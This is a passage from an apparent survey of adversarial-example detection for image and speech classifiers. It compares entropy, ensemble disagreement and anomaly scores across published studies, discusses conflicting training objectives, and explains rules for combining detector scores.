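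Kopetzki and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the true positive rate, and the area is the average precision over all levels of recall. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, random guessing gives an AUC-PR of 0.5. The worst possible score, about 0.31, occurs when every clean input ranks above every attacked one. The precision at recall r is then r/(1 + r), and its average from r = 0 to r = 1 is 1 − log 2, or 0.307.

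On CIFAR-10, with the L2 size of the change in the first column, two of the networks gave these results:

| Attack size | PostNet's accuracy under PGD | AUC-PR, PostNet, PGD | AUC-PR, DDNet, PGD | AUC-PR, PostNet, FGSM | AUC-PR, DDNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.5% | 0.634 | 0.558 | 0.621 | 0.572 |
| 0.2 | 51.7% | 0.669 | 0.605 | 0.672 | 0.629 |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 0.421 | 0.573 | 0.657 | 0.691 |
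| 1.0 | 2.2% | 0.329 | 0.387 | 0.631 | 0.687 |
| 2.0 | 0.8% | 0.316 | 0.323 | 0.654 | 0.697 |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

Detection of PGD improved at first as the attack grew, then fell almost to the minimum. It was best at a size of 0.2, when PostNet still classified about half the images correctly. Once the attack almost always succeeded, PostNet's predictions were more certain for nearly every attacked image than for nearly every clean one. In one example, PostNet classified a frog correctly before the attack but as a deer and a bird after it, with at least as much evidence for the wrong answers as for the right one.

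FGSM did not produce this collapse, and both networks detected it best at its largest size. This fits the explanation for the ensemble results. A larger budget gives PGD more room to steer the image towards a confident wrong answer, whereas a larger single FGSM step only moves the image further.

The rise and fall was common on images but not universal. On CIFAR-10, the prior network's AUC-PR rose and then fell, while the evidential network's declined slowly from 0.484 to 0.425. On handwritten digits, all four networks rose and fell, with much higher peaks. The prior network reached 0.971 at an attack size of 0.5, but its accuracy was still 97.4%, so nearly all the attacks it detected had failed. At a size of 4.0, its accuracy was 4.8% and its AUC-PR was 0.829. The paper's conclusion that none of these networks can detect PGD is therefore too strong for handwritten digits.

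PostNet showed the reverse pattern on a dataset of electric motor measurements, where its AUC-PR fell from 0.477 to 0.369 and then rose to 0.990 for the largest attack. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute this to its density estimates, which work better on tabular data than on images. A density estimate works like an anomaly score, so detection plausibly improves as an attack moves the input further from the training data, even while the prediction becomes more confident.

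PostNet's mutual information also rose for large attacks on CIFAR-10, from 0.522 at the smallest size to 0.807 at the largest. The other three networks showed no such benefit, and their mutual information gave almost the same results as differential entropy. This differs from real ensembles because a single network computes its mutual information from the same outputs that the attacker is changing, so there are no untouched networks to disagree with it.

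On CIFAR-10, the paper reports identical values for differential entropy and precision α₀ for every network and attack size. The two scores differ on the other datasets, so one set may be a copying error. The pattern of rise and fall doesn't depend on these values, because mutual information also rises and falls for DDNet and the prior network.

Very small attacks are hard to detect for a different reason. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) applied PGD with an L∞ budget of only 1/255 to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and out-of-distribution detectors flagged few of the resulting images. The paper argues that this is correct because such small changes leave an image closer to normal data than to anything unfamiliar. However, an operator trying to detect attacks still needs to catch these images if the prediction has changed.

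In Kopetzki and colleagues' tests, training on attacked images made predictions more accurate under attack but did not improve attack detection for any of the networks.

### Iterative attacks on speech

Entropy did much better in speech recognition. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* used a system that recognises sequences of spoken digits. A small neural network assigns each moment of sound to one of 95 states, and a decoder then finds the most likely sequence of digits. The attacker used PGD to make the system output a different, randomly chosen sequence.

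The researchers compared a single ordinary network with a five-network ensemble, a network with dropout and a Bayesian neural network, which samples its weights from a learned distribution. For each score, they fitted a normal distribution to 1,000 ordinary recordings and flagged values that were improbable under it. This detector reacts to unusually low values as well as high ones, so it needs no assumption about the direction of the change. The AUCs for 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attacked recordings were:

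| Network | Entropy, budget 0.02 | Mutual information, budget 0.02 | Entropy, budget 0.05 | Mutual information, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.997 | – | 0.989 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Dropout | 0.991 | 0.411 | 0.978 | 0.498 |
| Bayesian network | 0.998 | 0.462 | 0.988 | 0.794 |

Entropy was the only score that worked with every network. Mutual information was slightly better than entropy for the ensemble at the larger budget but close to useless with dropout. Prediction variance was even less stable. With dropout, its AUC was 0.937 at the smaller budget and 0.637 at the larger one.

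One possible reason for the difference from images is that a recording requires many predictions. The detector uses the highest entropy at any moment, so an attack would have to make the network confident throughout the recording to get a low score. The attack in this experiment was also weak against the three networks designed to measure uncertainty, where only about 40% to 70% of the words in the output matched the attacker's target, even at larger budgets.

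These results may not carry over to ordinary speech recognition. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the vocabulary was ten digits. The researchers say that a system with a large vocabulary might behave differently.

### Smallest-perturbation attacks

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 should leave predictive entropy high, and their small changes to the input should make anomaly detection harder. This suggests that entropy would detect them better than anomaly scores would, but the main tests of these attacks compare anomaly scores with one another rather than with entropy.

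*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) applied FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used a ResNet to extract features. Its anomaly detector matched or beat LID and the Mahalanobis distance in simpler cases, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the standard Mahalanobis detector did better than the paper's detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The paper suggests that its detector's covariance estimates were unstable because it has to estimate how a large number of features vary together across many classes.

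Lee and colleagues had also found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better on DeepFool, but they tuned the detector on examples of that attack. Neither result shows how well plain entropy would have done on the same images. A useful test would compute entropy, mutual information and a Mahalanobis distance on one set of Carlini-Wagner images while raising κ, to find the value at which another score detects them better than entropy.

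### Patch, geometric and functional attacks

Attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel have received much less attention. *AEGIS* covers patch, geometric and functional attacks on Tiny ImageNet, as well as FGSM and PGD. Geometric attacks rotate, shift, scale or warp an image. Functional attacks change properties such as texture or material while keeping the image plausible.

The system first uses a network trained to recognise the five kinds of attack. It then makes ten altered copies of the image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the model's predictions and features vary. An evidential classifier uses these measurements to label the image as clean or as one of the five attacks. The results on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 images per attack were:

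| Input | Entropy of the detector's output | AUC of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.23 | – |
| FGSM | 1.12 | 0.961 |
| PGD | 1.45 | 0.942 |
| Patch | 1.33 | 0.910 |
| Geometric | 1.38 | 0.883 |
| Functional | 1.41 | 0.894 |

The entropies are far higher for every attack than for clean images. They measure uncertainty in the detector's predictions, not the attacked network's, so they do not contradict the finding that PGD lowers the attacked network's entropy. With six possible labels the maximum is 1.79, so a value of 1.45 means that the detector spread its probability over several labels. Higher entropy did not mean better detection, since FGSM had the lowest entropy of the five attacks and the highest AUC.

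The AUCs measure the whole system, so they don't show which signal detected a patch or a rotation. Removing one component at a time lowered the overall AUC from 0.921 to between 0.858 and 0.887, with the largest drop when an ordinary softmax replaced the evidential classifier. A version labelled as having no defence scored 0.802. These results suggest that the components work better together, but the paper doesn't report them separately for each attack.

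The paper gives no perturbation sizes, so its FGSM and PGD results can't be compared with those of other studies. It also says the evidential classifier was trained only on clean images, but a classifier can't learn to tell five attacks apart that way.

The system did somewhat worse on attacks it was not trained on. Its AUC was 0.865 for PGD combined with rotation and scaling, and about 0.84 to 0.86 for AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. These figures are probably a better guide to its performance on a new attack than those in the table, but they come from a single system tested offline, and the tests did not include physical attacks such as printed patches.

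### Black-box and transfer attacks

Black-box attacks, which don't have access to the model's gradients, may affect predictive entropy differently from white-box attacks, which do. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) studied classifiers that distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Successful white-box attacks, including an iterative version of FGSM, tended to produce low entropy, while two black-box attacks, Square Attack and Pixle, often produced high entropy. A likely reason is that many black-box attacks stop as soon as the label changes, because each further attempt requires another query.

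The paper therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on entropy and flags any input outside them, which avoids having to guess in advance whether an attack will raise or lower entropy. The test also rejects clean images at both ends of the normal range, so for the same false positive rate each limit has to be looser than a single threshold. This test misses any attack that leaves the entropy between the limits.

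*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) computes an entropy score as a mask slides across the image. The score differed visibly between clean images and images produced by many attacks, but four attack methods gave score distributions similar to those of clean images.

The results for transfer attacks are also mixed. Lu and colleagues found that LID failed against them, but *AEGIS* detected FGSM and PGD images crafted on two other networks with AUCs between 0.882 and 0.912. FGSM was easier to detect than PGD for both networks. Because these figures again describe the whole system, they don't show which of entropy, disagreement or an anomaly score would work best alone.

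### Distorted images that keep their label

Some attacks aim to change the image beyond recognition without changing the prediction. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) produced images that the target model still classified correctly every time. Other recognition models, which stood in for human viewers, did much worse on them.

Uncertainty scores work poorly against this attack because it keeps the model confident. The model's highest class probability and energy, a score computed from the overall size of the logits, each flagged almost none of the adversarial images. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them and was less reliable on ordinary out-of-distribution images.

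However, another anomaly score, based on nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, flagged none. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths, so this score would have missed an attack that mainly changed the length of the feature vector or changed its direction only slightly. The result supports the Mahalanobis distance for this attack but not anomaly scores in general. An attacker who took the detector into account also reduced the Mahalanobis detection rate to zero.

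### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

A detector should not treat every unfamiliar photograph as an attack. Schweighofer and colleagues measured how the scores respond to such images by testing each of their four ensembles on four other datasets, which gave 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. For example, they tested an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 on images from CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

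Predictive entropy and the total score that had also worked well against FGSM were the two best scores on average. A disagreement measure came first in only one of the 16 pairs, where the ensemble was trained on Tiny ImageNet and the unfamiliar images were house numbers. This contradicts the common assumption that epistemic uncertainty is the best sign of an unfamiliar input. The paper suggests that the familiar datasets contain little ambiguity, so images rarely have high entropy for reasons other than being unfamiliar.

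The general pattern held for two other image networks, DenseNet-169 and RegNet, although expected entropy did slightly better than predictive entropy on them. Disagreement also did worse than the best entropy scores when dropout or the Laplace approximation replaced the ensemble.

On CIFAR-10-C, however, ensemble disagreement detected moderate image corruption better than entropy did. With dropout, the best entropy and disagreement scores were about equal except at the highest severity, and with the Laplace approximation, entropy was better at every severity. The separately trained networks in an ensemble probably respond to noise and blur in more varied ways than networks sampled around a single solution.

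Entropy was the best score for detecting both FGSM attacks and unfamiliar photographs, while ensemble disagreement was the best for both PGD attacks and moderate corruption. The score that detects each attack most reliably is thus also the most sensitive to one kind of harmless input. Tests that use only clean images from the training distribution as normal inputs will therefore underestimate an attack detector's false positive rate.

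### The best signal for each family

An empty cell in the table below means that the studies discussed here offer no good comparison of signals. The entries from Schweighofer and colleagues compare only uncertainty scores, so an anomaly score might do better.

| Input | Best signal | Study | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack on images | Predictive or expected entropy of an ensemble | Schweighofer and colleagues | Moderate: several datasets, but Smith and Gal found entropy close to guessing |
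| Iterative attack on images | Ensemble disagreement | Schweighofer and colleagues | Moderate: Smith and Gal's results agree, but this attack targeted only one network |
| Iterative attack on speech | Predictive entropy | *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* | Limited: four small networks and a vocabulary of ten digits |
| Smallest-perturbation attack | | *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* | Compares anomaly scores only |
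| Patch, geometric or functional attack | | *AEGIS* | One combined system, with no separate results for each signal |
| Black-box attack using queries | | *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* | Entropy was often high, but only for classifiers of real and AI-generated images |
| Transfer attack | | *AEGIS* | One combined system |
| Distorted image that keeps its label | Mahalanobis distance | *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* | Limited: one study, in which another anomaly score detected nothing |
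| Unfamiliar image, no attack | Predictive entropy | Schweighofer and colleagues | Fairly strong: 16 dataset pairs and three network designs |
| Moderately corrupted image, no attack | Ensemble disagreement | Schweighofer and colleagues | Moderate: 15 corruptions of one dataset, but not with other sampling methods |

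## Why several signals are hard to optimise at once

A defender could try to train a model so that entropy, disagreement and anomaly scores all respond strongly to attacked inputs. But the definitions of the scores limit how far this can succeed, however the model is trained, and training goals that share the same weights often require conflicting changes to them.

### A ceiling on entropy and disagreement

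Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, and with K classes it cannot exceed log K. Expected entropy reaches log K only when every model gives every class the same probability. The models then agree completely, so mutual information is zero.

With two classes the ceiling is 1 bit. Two models whose predictions lie equally far on either side of 0.5 always reach it:

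| Probability of "cat" from each model | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.89 and 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

Along this path, any gain in one score is an equal loss in the other.

Expected entropy and mutual information can both be higher when there are more classes. Suppose five models classify images into ten classes, and each splits its probability evenly between two classes that no other model chose. Expected entropy is then 0.693 nats, and mutual information is 1.609 nats, the maximum for five models. Their sum is 2.303 nats, or log 10, which is the ceiling for ten classes. Most predictions are far below this ceiling, so training could raise both scores on an image that the ensemble now classifies with confidence.

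The ceiling exists because the epistemic and aleatoric parts are measured on the same scale as their total. Wimmer and colleagues mention a decomposition for sets of probability distributions that avoids this ceiling, in which the epistemic part can be twice as large as the aleatoric part. Anomaly scores computed from features have no such ceiling.

### When one step helps both goals

Below the ceiling, the difficulty comes from training. A network learns through many small changes to its weights, each of which lowers a loss that measures how far the network is from a goal. For each goal, one direction of change lowers the loss fastest. We call this direction the goal's gradient, although strictly it is minus the gradient of the loss.

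Suppose a network has only two weights. The gradient of goal A is (1, 0) and the gradient of goal B is (−0.8, 0.6), so raising the first weight helps A and harms B. The usual approach is to add the gradients after multiplying one of them by a factor w, which gives the step (1 − 0.8w, 0.6w). For a small step, the effect on a goal is the dot product of the step and that goal's gradient:

| w | Effect on A (1 − 0.8w) | Effect on B (w − 0.8) |
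|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Both goals improve only if w lies between 0.8 and 1.25.

If B's gradient becomes ten times larger, (−8, 6), the effects on A and B become 1 − 8w and 100w − 8, and both are positive only when w is between 0.08 and 0.125. The earlier choice of w = 1 now has an effect of −7 on A. If the gradients are exactly opposed, as with (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the effects are 1 − w and w − 1, and no w makes both positive.

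The sizes of the gradients therefore determine where the range lies, and the angle φ between them determines how wide it is. The upper end divided by the lower end is 1/cos²φ, which is 1.56 in the example, where the cosine is −0.8, and only 1.02 at a cosine of −0.99. Gradient sizes change during training, so a fixed w can start inside the range and later fall outside it.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative (*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, 2020). They argue that conflict does little harm by itself, since following the summed gradient still lowers the total loss, but that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant goal less, and harm the other goal more, than expected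 from the gradients alone.

### Pareto optimality and methods for conflicting goals

A setting of the weights is Pareto optimal if no other setting improves one goal without making another worse. The results of all such settings form the Pareto frontier. At a Pareto optimal setting, the gradients of two goals must be exactly opposed, or one of them must be zero, because otherwise some small step would improve both. The gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) conflict but are not exactly opposed, so the network has not reached the frontier and both goals can still improve. With a badly chosen w, however, a step improves one goal and worsens the other.

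Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, doesn't require choosing w. It removes from each conflicting gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48) and (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6). The new gradients sum to (0.36, 1.08), which improves each goal by 0.36. With the larger gradient for B, the sum is (0.36, 6.48), which still improves A by 0.36 and improves B by 36.

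When the gradients are exactly opposed, PCGrad removes both and training stops. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, the method either reaches the lowest total loss or stops in this way. They consider stopping unlikely in practice because each step uses a random sample of the training data, which makes exactly opposed gradients rare.

According to *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026), GradNorm adjusts the loss weights during training to correct for unequal gradient sizes, while MGDA solves an optimisation problem to find a direction that improves every goal. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes CAGrad as a method meant to lower every individual loss as well as the average.

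The evidence for these remedies is mixed. Yu and colleagues report large gains, including one of more than 30 percentage points on a multi-task reinforcement learning problem. But *Recon* (2023) measured the angles between gradients throughout training and found that such methods made conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more common in others. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if it processes the goals in random order, which suggests removing the conflicting part is not always right.

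Gradient conflicts are common in image networks and small language models, but *PiKE* (2025) found them rare in the training of large language models, where the gradients of different tasks mostly pointed in similar directions or were nearly perpendicular. None of these studies measured the angle between the gradients of an entropy goal and a disagreement goal in an attack detector, so how often those two conflict is unknown.

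### Training an ensemble to disagree

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, tried to obtain accuracy and disagreement from the same networks. They trained five networks together with the loss

J = Jₑ(x) + λ Jₐ(x̃)

Jₑ is the ordinary classification loss on a clean image x, averaged over the networks. Jₐ is the average agreement between pairs of networks on x̃, a copy of x with random noise added. Agreement is the dot product of the two networks' predicted probabilities. If both networks give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, their agreement is 0.82. If one of them reverses these probabilities, it is 0.18.

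Training can lower the penalty by raising expected entropy instead of making the networks differ. For example, if every network assigns equal probability to all ten classes, their agreement is only 0.1, even though their mutual information is zero.

The two terms conflict because the clean and noisy images are so similar. For CIFAR-10, the noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, about the size of a standard attack budget. An ordinary network usually still classifies an image with this much noise correctly, so the penalty often applies when the networks agree on the right answer.

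At test time, each network ranks the classes, starting from 0 for the most likely. The detector adds up the five ranks of each class and takes the smallest total as its disagreement score. If three networks rank "cat" first and two rank it second, the total for "cat" is 2. These are the shares of images that the detector flagged when the attacks used the ensemble's weights but ignored the detector:

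| Input | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.7% | 68.1% |

The detector's clearest drawback is that it raises many false alarms on harmless noise. The ensemble classified 76.9% of all noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 83.9% of those the detector accepted, so it would have classified about two thirds of the rejected noisy images correctly. For digits, the share was more than 90%. The FGSM result probably overstates the detector's performance, because Bagnall and colleagues chose the training noise partly by how well the detector caught FGSM attacks.

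Increasing the training weight λ trades accuracy on clean images for disagreement on altered ones. The paper doesn't show how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in disagreement, because it reports only one trained ensemble per dataset and no comparable ensemble with λ = 0. Its tables for several values of λ vary the weight in the attacker's objective, not in training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.6%, but without a baseline we can't tell how much the penalty lowered it.

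### The accuracy cost of diversity

A much larger experiment did vary the weight in training. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, most with four networks each, and added one of four terms to the loss to encourage or discourage disagreement. One of these terms is exactly mutual information.

Whether encouraging disagreement improved accuracy depended on the size of the networks. It improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5% accurate with ordinary training, 71.1% with moderate encouragement to disagree and 70.2% with strong encouragement. Discouraging disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

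Abe and colleagues attribute this to the large share of predictions that large networks get right with high confidence. If four networks all give the correct class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree more only if at least one gives it a lower probability. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.885. More disagreement would help on images that the ensemble gets wrong, but the training term that encourages it can't target only those images. In their CIFAR-10 ensembles, most of the images on which disagreement rose were ones that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly.

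Two further results support the explanation. The harm was smaller when the loss discouraged confident predictions. Large ensembles that predict a number instead of a class could benefit from disagreement, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

The study measured accuracy and did not test whether disagreement helps detect attacks. A defender might accept losing half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet if disagreement exposed many more attacks. Still, the findings suggest that a detector should not encourage disagreement everywhere, because more disagreement on clean images raises the baseline score that attacked images must exceed. Bagnall and colleagues avoided this in principle by applying their penalty only to altered images, but their detector still flagged many harmless images.

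Ensembles can gain diversity without an explicit penalty, for example by combining different network designs. Abe and colleagues found that this helped slightly at a given level of individual performance. Using better networks helped far more, even though their predictions are more similar.

### Confident on known data, flat elsewhere

A related conflict arises within a single prior network. The network should predict a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class for a familiar image, and a flat distribution for an unfamiliar one. In a flat distribution, every set of class probabilities is equally likely.

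In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) trained a network both to classify familiar images and to detect unfamiliar ones. Their loss added two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one for each kind of image, between the network's distribution and a target. The targets for familiar images were so concentrated that the loss was hard to minimise, so the researchers spread them out slightly. They also suggested adding the ordinary classification loss as an auxiliary term. The resulting network detected house numbers much better than an ordinary network, with an AUC of 0.985 instead of 0.908, but misclassified slightly more CIFAR-10 test images, 8.5% instead of 8.0%.

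Performance was much worse without auxiliary loss terms. Malinin and Gales explained why in 2019: each training image has a single label rather than a distribution over labels. If an ambiguous digit is labelled 1 half the time and 7 half the time, its target is a Dirichlet with parameters (101, 1) for one label and (1, 101) for the other. The original loss, the forward divergence, averages these into a target with two peaks and heavily penalises a network that gives low density to either. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only if its precision is very low.

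The reversed divergence swaps the network's distribution and the target in the formula. Averaging the two labels then gives a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the two sets, (51, 51). This has one narrow peak at equal probabilities, as it should for a familiar but ambiguous image. For a network free to predict any Dirichlet, the best solutions are:

| Image and training loss | Dirichlet parameters | Mutual information (nats) |
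|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit, forward divergence | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.457 |
| Ambiguous digit, reversed divergence | (51, 51) | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar image, either loss | (1, 1) | 0.193 |

The forward loss makes a familiar but ambiguous digit look more unfamiliar than an unfamiliar image. Malinin and Gales saw this reversal on artificial data with three overlapping classes, and one of their 2018 results is consistent with it. When they added strong noise to handwritten digits in both training and testing, the network's mutual information separated digits from unfamiliar characters with an AUC of only 0.223, which means it was usually higher for the digits.

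Reversing the divergence also removed the need for an auxiliary loss. In an appendix, Malinin and Gales show that the reversed loss is approximately the ordinary classification loss, multiplied by a constant, plus a term that sets the precision. The error rates without auxiliary losses were:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Forward divergence | Reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.3% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
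| CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4% | – | 28.1% |

Most of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty therefore came from the choice of loss. The designer must still weight the two goals by hand. Malinin and Gales gave the second term of the loss a weight between 1 and 10 when it used unfamiliar images, and 30 when it used images attacked with FGSM.

Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that an attack must change the label while leaving several uncertainty scores unchanged, and these goals conflict. For attacked images, they set a target that combines the correct class with low precision. With ten classes, the target precision is 11 for an attacked image and 110 for a clean one.

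### Training for robustness and uncertainty together

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, is the usual way to make predictions robust, but it does not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compared many such methods using the same networks and attacks, and measured how well uncertainty ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. Several methods produced more correct predictions under attack, but their uncertainty was worse at separating the remaining errors from the correct predictions. A network that was harder to fool could therefore be more confident when an attack succeeded.

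The paper proposes a loss with two terms. The first trains an evidential network on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters that the network outputs for a clean image and for an attacked copy. During training, the attack searches for the image that changes these outputs most, whether or not the predicted label changes. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, the precision changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%.

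On CIFAR-10, this method achieved a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods, moving the Pareto frontier. The comparison averaged results over clean and attacked images and over four ways of varying the training images. The improvement suggests that the earlier methods had not reached the best possible trade-off, and that part of the conflict came from their loss functions.

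But the method has a different goal from an attack detector. It is meant to keep accepting an altered image if the prediction remains correct, and to raise uncertainty only when the attack causes an error. The more closely the outputs for clean and attacked copies match, the less useful an uncertainty score is for detecting the alteration. Malinin and Gales did the opposite, training their network to give attacked images the correct label with a tenth of the precision used for clean ones. A designer therefore has to decide whether the score should detect wrong predictions or altered inputs, because one network can't give a correctly classified altered image both low and high uncertainty.

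Work on out-of-distribution detection shows that covering several goals requires a separate loss term for each. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) considers attackers who make a normal image look unfamiliar and attackers who make an unfamiliar image look normal. An earlier method, ACET, trained only against the second attack and remained vulnerable to the first. ALOE trained against both but had no term for clean images. HALO has terms for clean and attacked versions of both normal and unfamiliar images, with adjustable weights. Compared with the next best method, it raised the average AUC by 0.03 on clean images, 0.09 when attackers altered normal images, 0.07 when they altered unfamiliar ones, and 0.05 when they altered both.

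Training a network against one attack can also weaken its existing defence against another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network already robust to small pixel changes and trained it briefly on each of 21 attacks in turn. Training on attacks with a limited pixel budget also made the network more robust to most semantic attacks, which change an image's meaningful properties, but training on most semantic attacks made it less robust to pixel changes.

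Goals conflict in training only where they share weights. *Recon* therefore finds the parts of a network where conflicts are worst and gives each task its own copy of them. Fitting a detector after the classifier is trained avoids the conflict entirely, so a Mahalanobis score computed this way cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy. But the detector must then use features the network learned only for classification, and feature collapse can make those useless for detection.

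## Combining signals into one decision

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged, compute several scores for each input, and combine them. The simplest rules give each score its own threshold. An "any" rule flags an input if at least one score exceeds its threshold, and an "all" rule flags it only if every score does. The defender can instead merge the scores into one number, using a weighted sum or a small classifier trained on the scores, and compare that number with a threshold.

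### False alarms under the "any" and "all" rules

Suppose three independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 5%. A normal input passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, so the "any" rule flags 14.3% of normal inputs. To keep the total at 5%, each detector must have a false positive rate of about 1.7%, because 0.983³ is 0.95. The "all" rule flags only 0.05³ of normal inputs, or 1 in 8,000. Its thresholds can be much looser, because each detector could flag 36.8% of normal inputs before the total reached 5%.

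Real detectors rarely make independent errors, since a noisy photograph can raise several scores at once. If the three detectors flag the same 5% of normal inputs, the "any" and "all" rules both have a false positive rate of 5%. Compared with independent errors, positive correlation therefore reduces false alarms under the "any" rule but increases them under the "all" rule, by a factor of 400 in this extreme case. If no two detectors flag the same normal input, the "any" rule flags 15% of normal inputs and the "all" rule flags none.

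An operator who doesn't know how correlated the three detectors are can set each one to flag 1.67% of normal inputs, a third of the 5% target. The "any" rule then flags at most 5% of normal inputs, even if the detectors' alarms never overlap. These thresholds are almost the same as those for independent detectors, but they are needlessly strict for strongly correlated ones and make them miss attacks. It is better to run the complete rule on normal data and adjust the thresholds until it flags 5%.

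The "any" rule's miss rate also depends on how correlated the detectors' misses are on attacked inputs. If two detectors each miss 30% of attacks, the rule misses 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss the same attacks.

The best rule depends on how an attack moves the scores. Suppose three independent scores have a Gaussian distribution on normal inputs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every rule has a total false positive rate of 5%. The detection rates are:

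| Effect of the attack | Any | All | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score rises by 3 | 82% | 14% | 53% | 71% |
| All three scores rise by 1 | 34% | 42% | 53% | 27% |
| One score falls by 3 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The "any" rule works best when one score reacts strongly and the others don't, while a sum works best when every score reacts slightly, because the small increases add up. Only the sum of squares detects the attack that lowers a score.

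*A Few Large Shifts* shows how far the "any" and "all" rules can differ. It reports how often the largest amplification between two layers and the Logit-layer Testing score each exceeded their normal bounds. The amplification alone exceeded its bound for 76.0% of Carlini-Wagner images, the Logit-layer score alone for 9.6%, both for 0.4% and neither for 14.0%, averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and network. An "any" rule would have flagged 86% of these images and an "all" rule 0.4%. Although the amplification can't be computed without the clean original, the result shows that two useful signals can exceed their bounds on almost entirely different attacked images.

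### Putting scores on a common scale

Adding raw scores gives the most weight to whichever score varies most. The entropy of a ten-class prediction is always between 0 and 2.30 nats. If 512 features follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal inputs from their class centre averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Even the largest possible change in entropy would hardly affect the sum. Scores can also differ in whether a high or low value suggests an attack, as with a high Mahalanobis distance and a low kernel density.

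Subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts the scores in the same units, but their distributions may still have different shapes. A value more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs in 0.13% of cases for a Gaussian distribution and in 1.8% for an exponential one. A standardised value this high is therefore much stronger evidence of an unusual input when the score has a Gaussian distribution than when it has an exponential one.

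*A Few Large Shifts* uses ranks to avoid both problems. It fuses Recovery Testing, which checks the intermediate layers, with Logit-layer Testing, which checks the output. For each of the two scores, the detector:

1. counts how many of n benign images have a score no higher than the new image's, adds a half, and divides by n;
2. finds the point on the standard Gaussian distribution that has this fraction of the distribution below it;
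3. squares the result.

The fused score is the sum of the two squares. Suppose the benign set has 5,000 images, and a new image's Recovery Testing score is higher than 4,875 of theirs. The fraction is 0.975, the Gaussian value is 1.96 and its square is 3.8. If the image's Logit-layer score equals the benign median, it adds nothing, and the total is 3.8. The method keeps the fraction between 1/(2n) and 1 − 1/(2n) so that the Gaussian value stays finite. With 5,000 benign images, one score can contribute at most 13.8.

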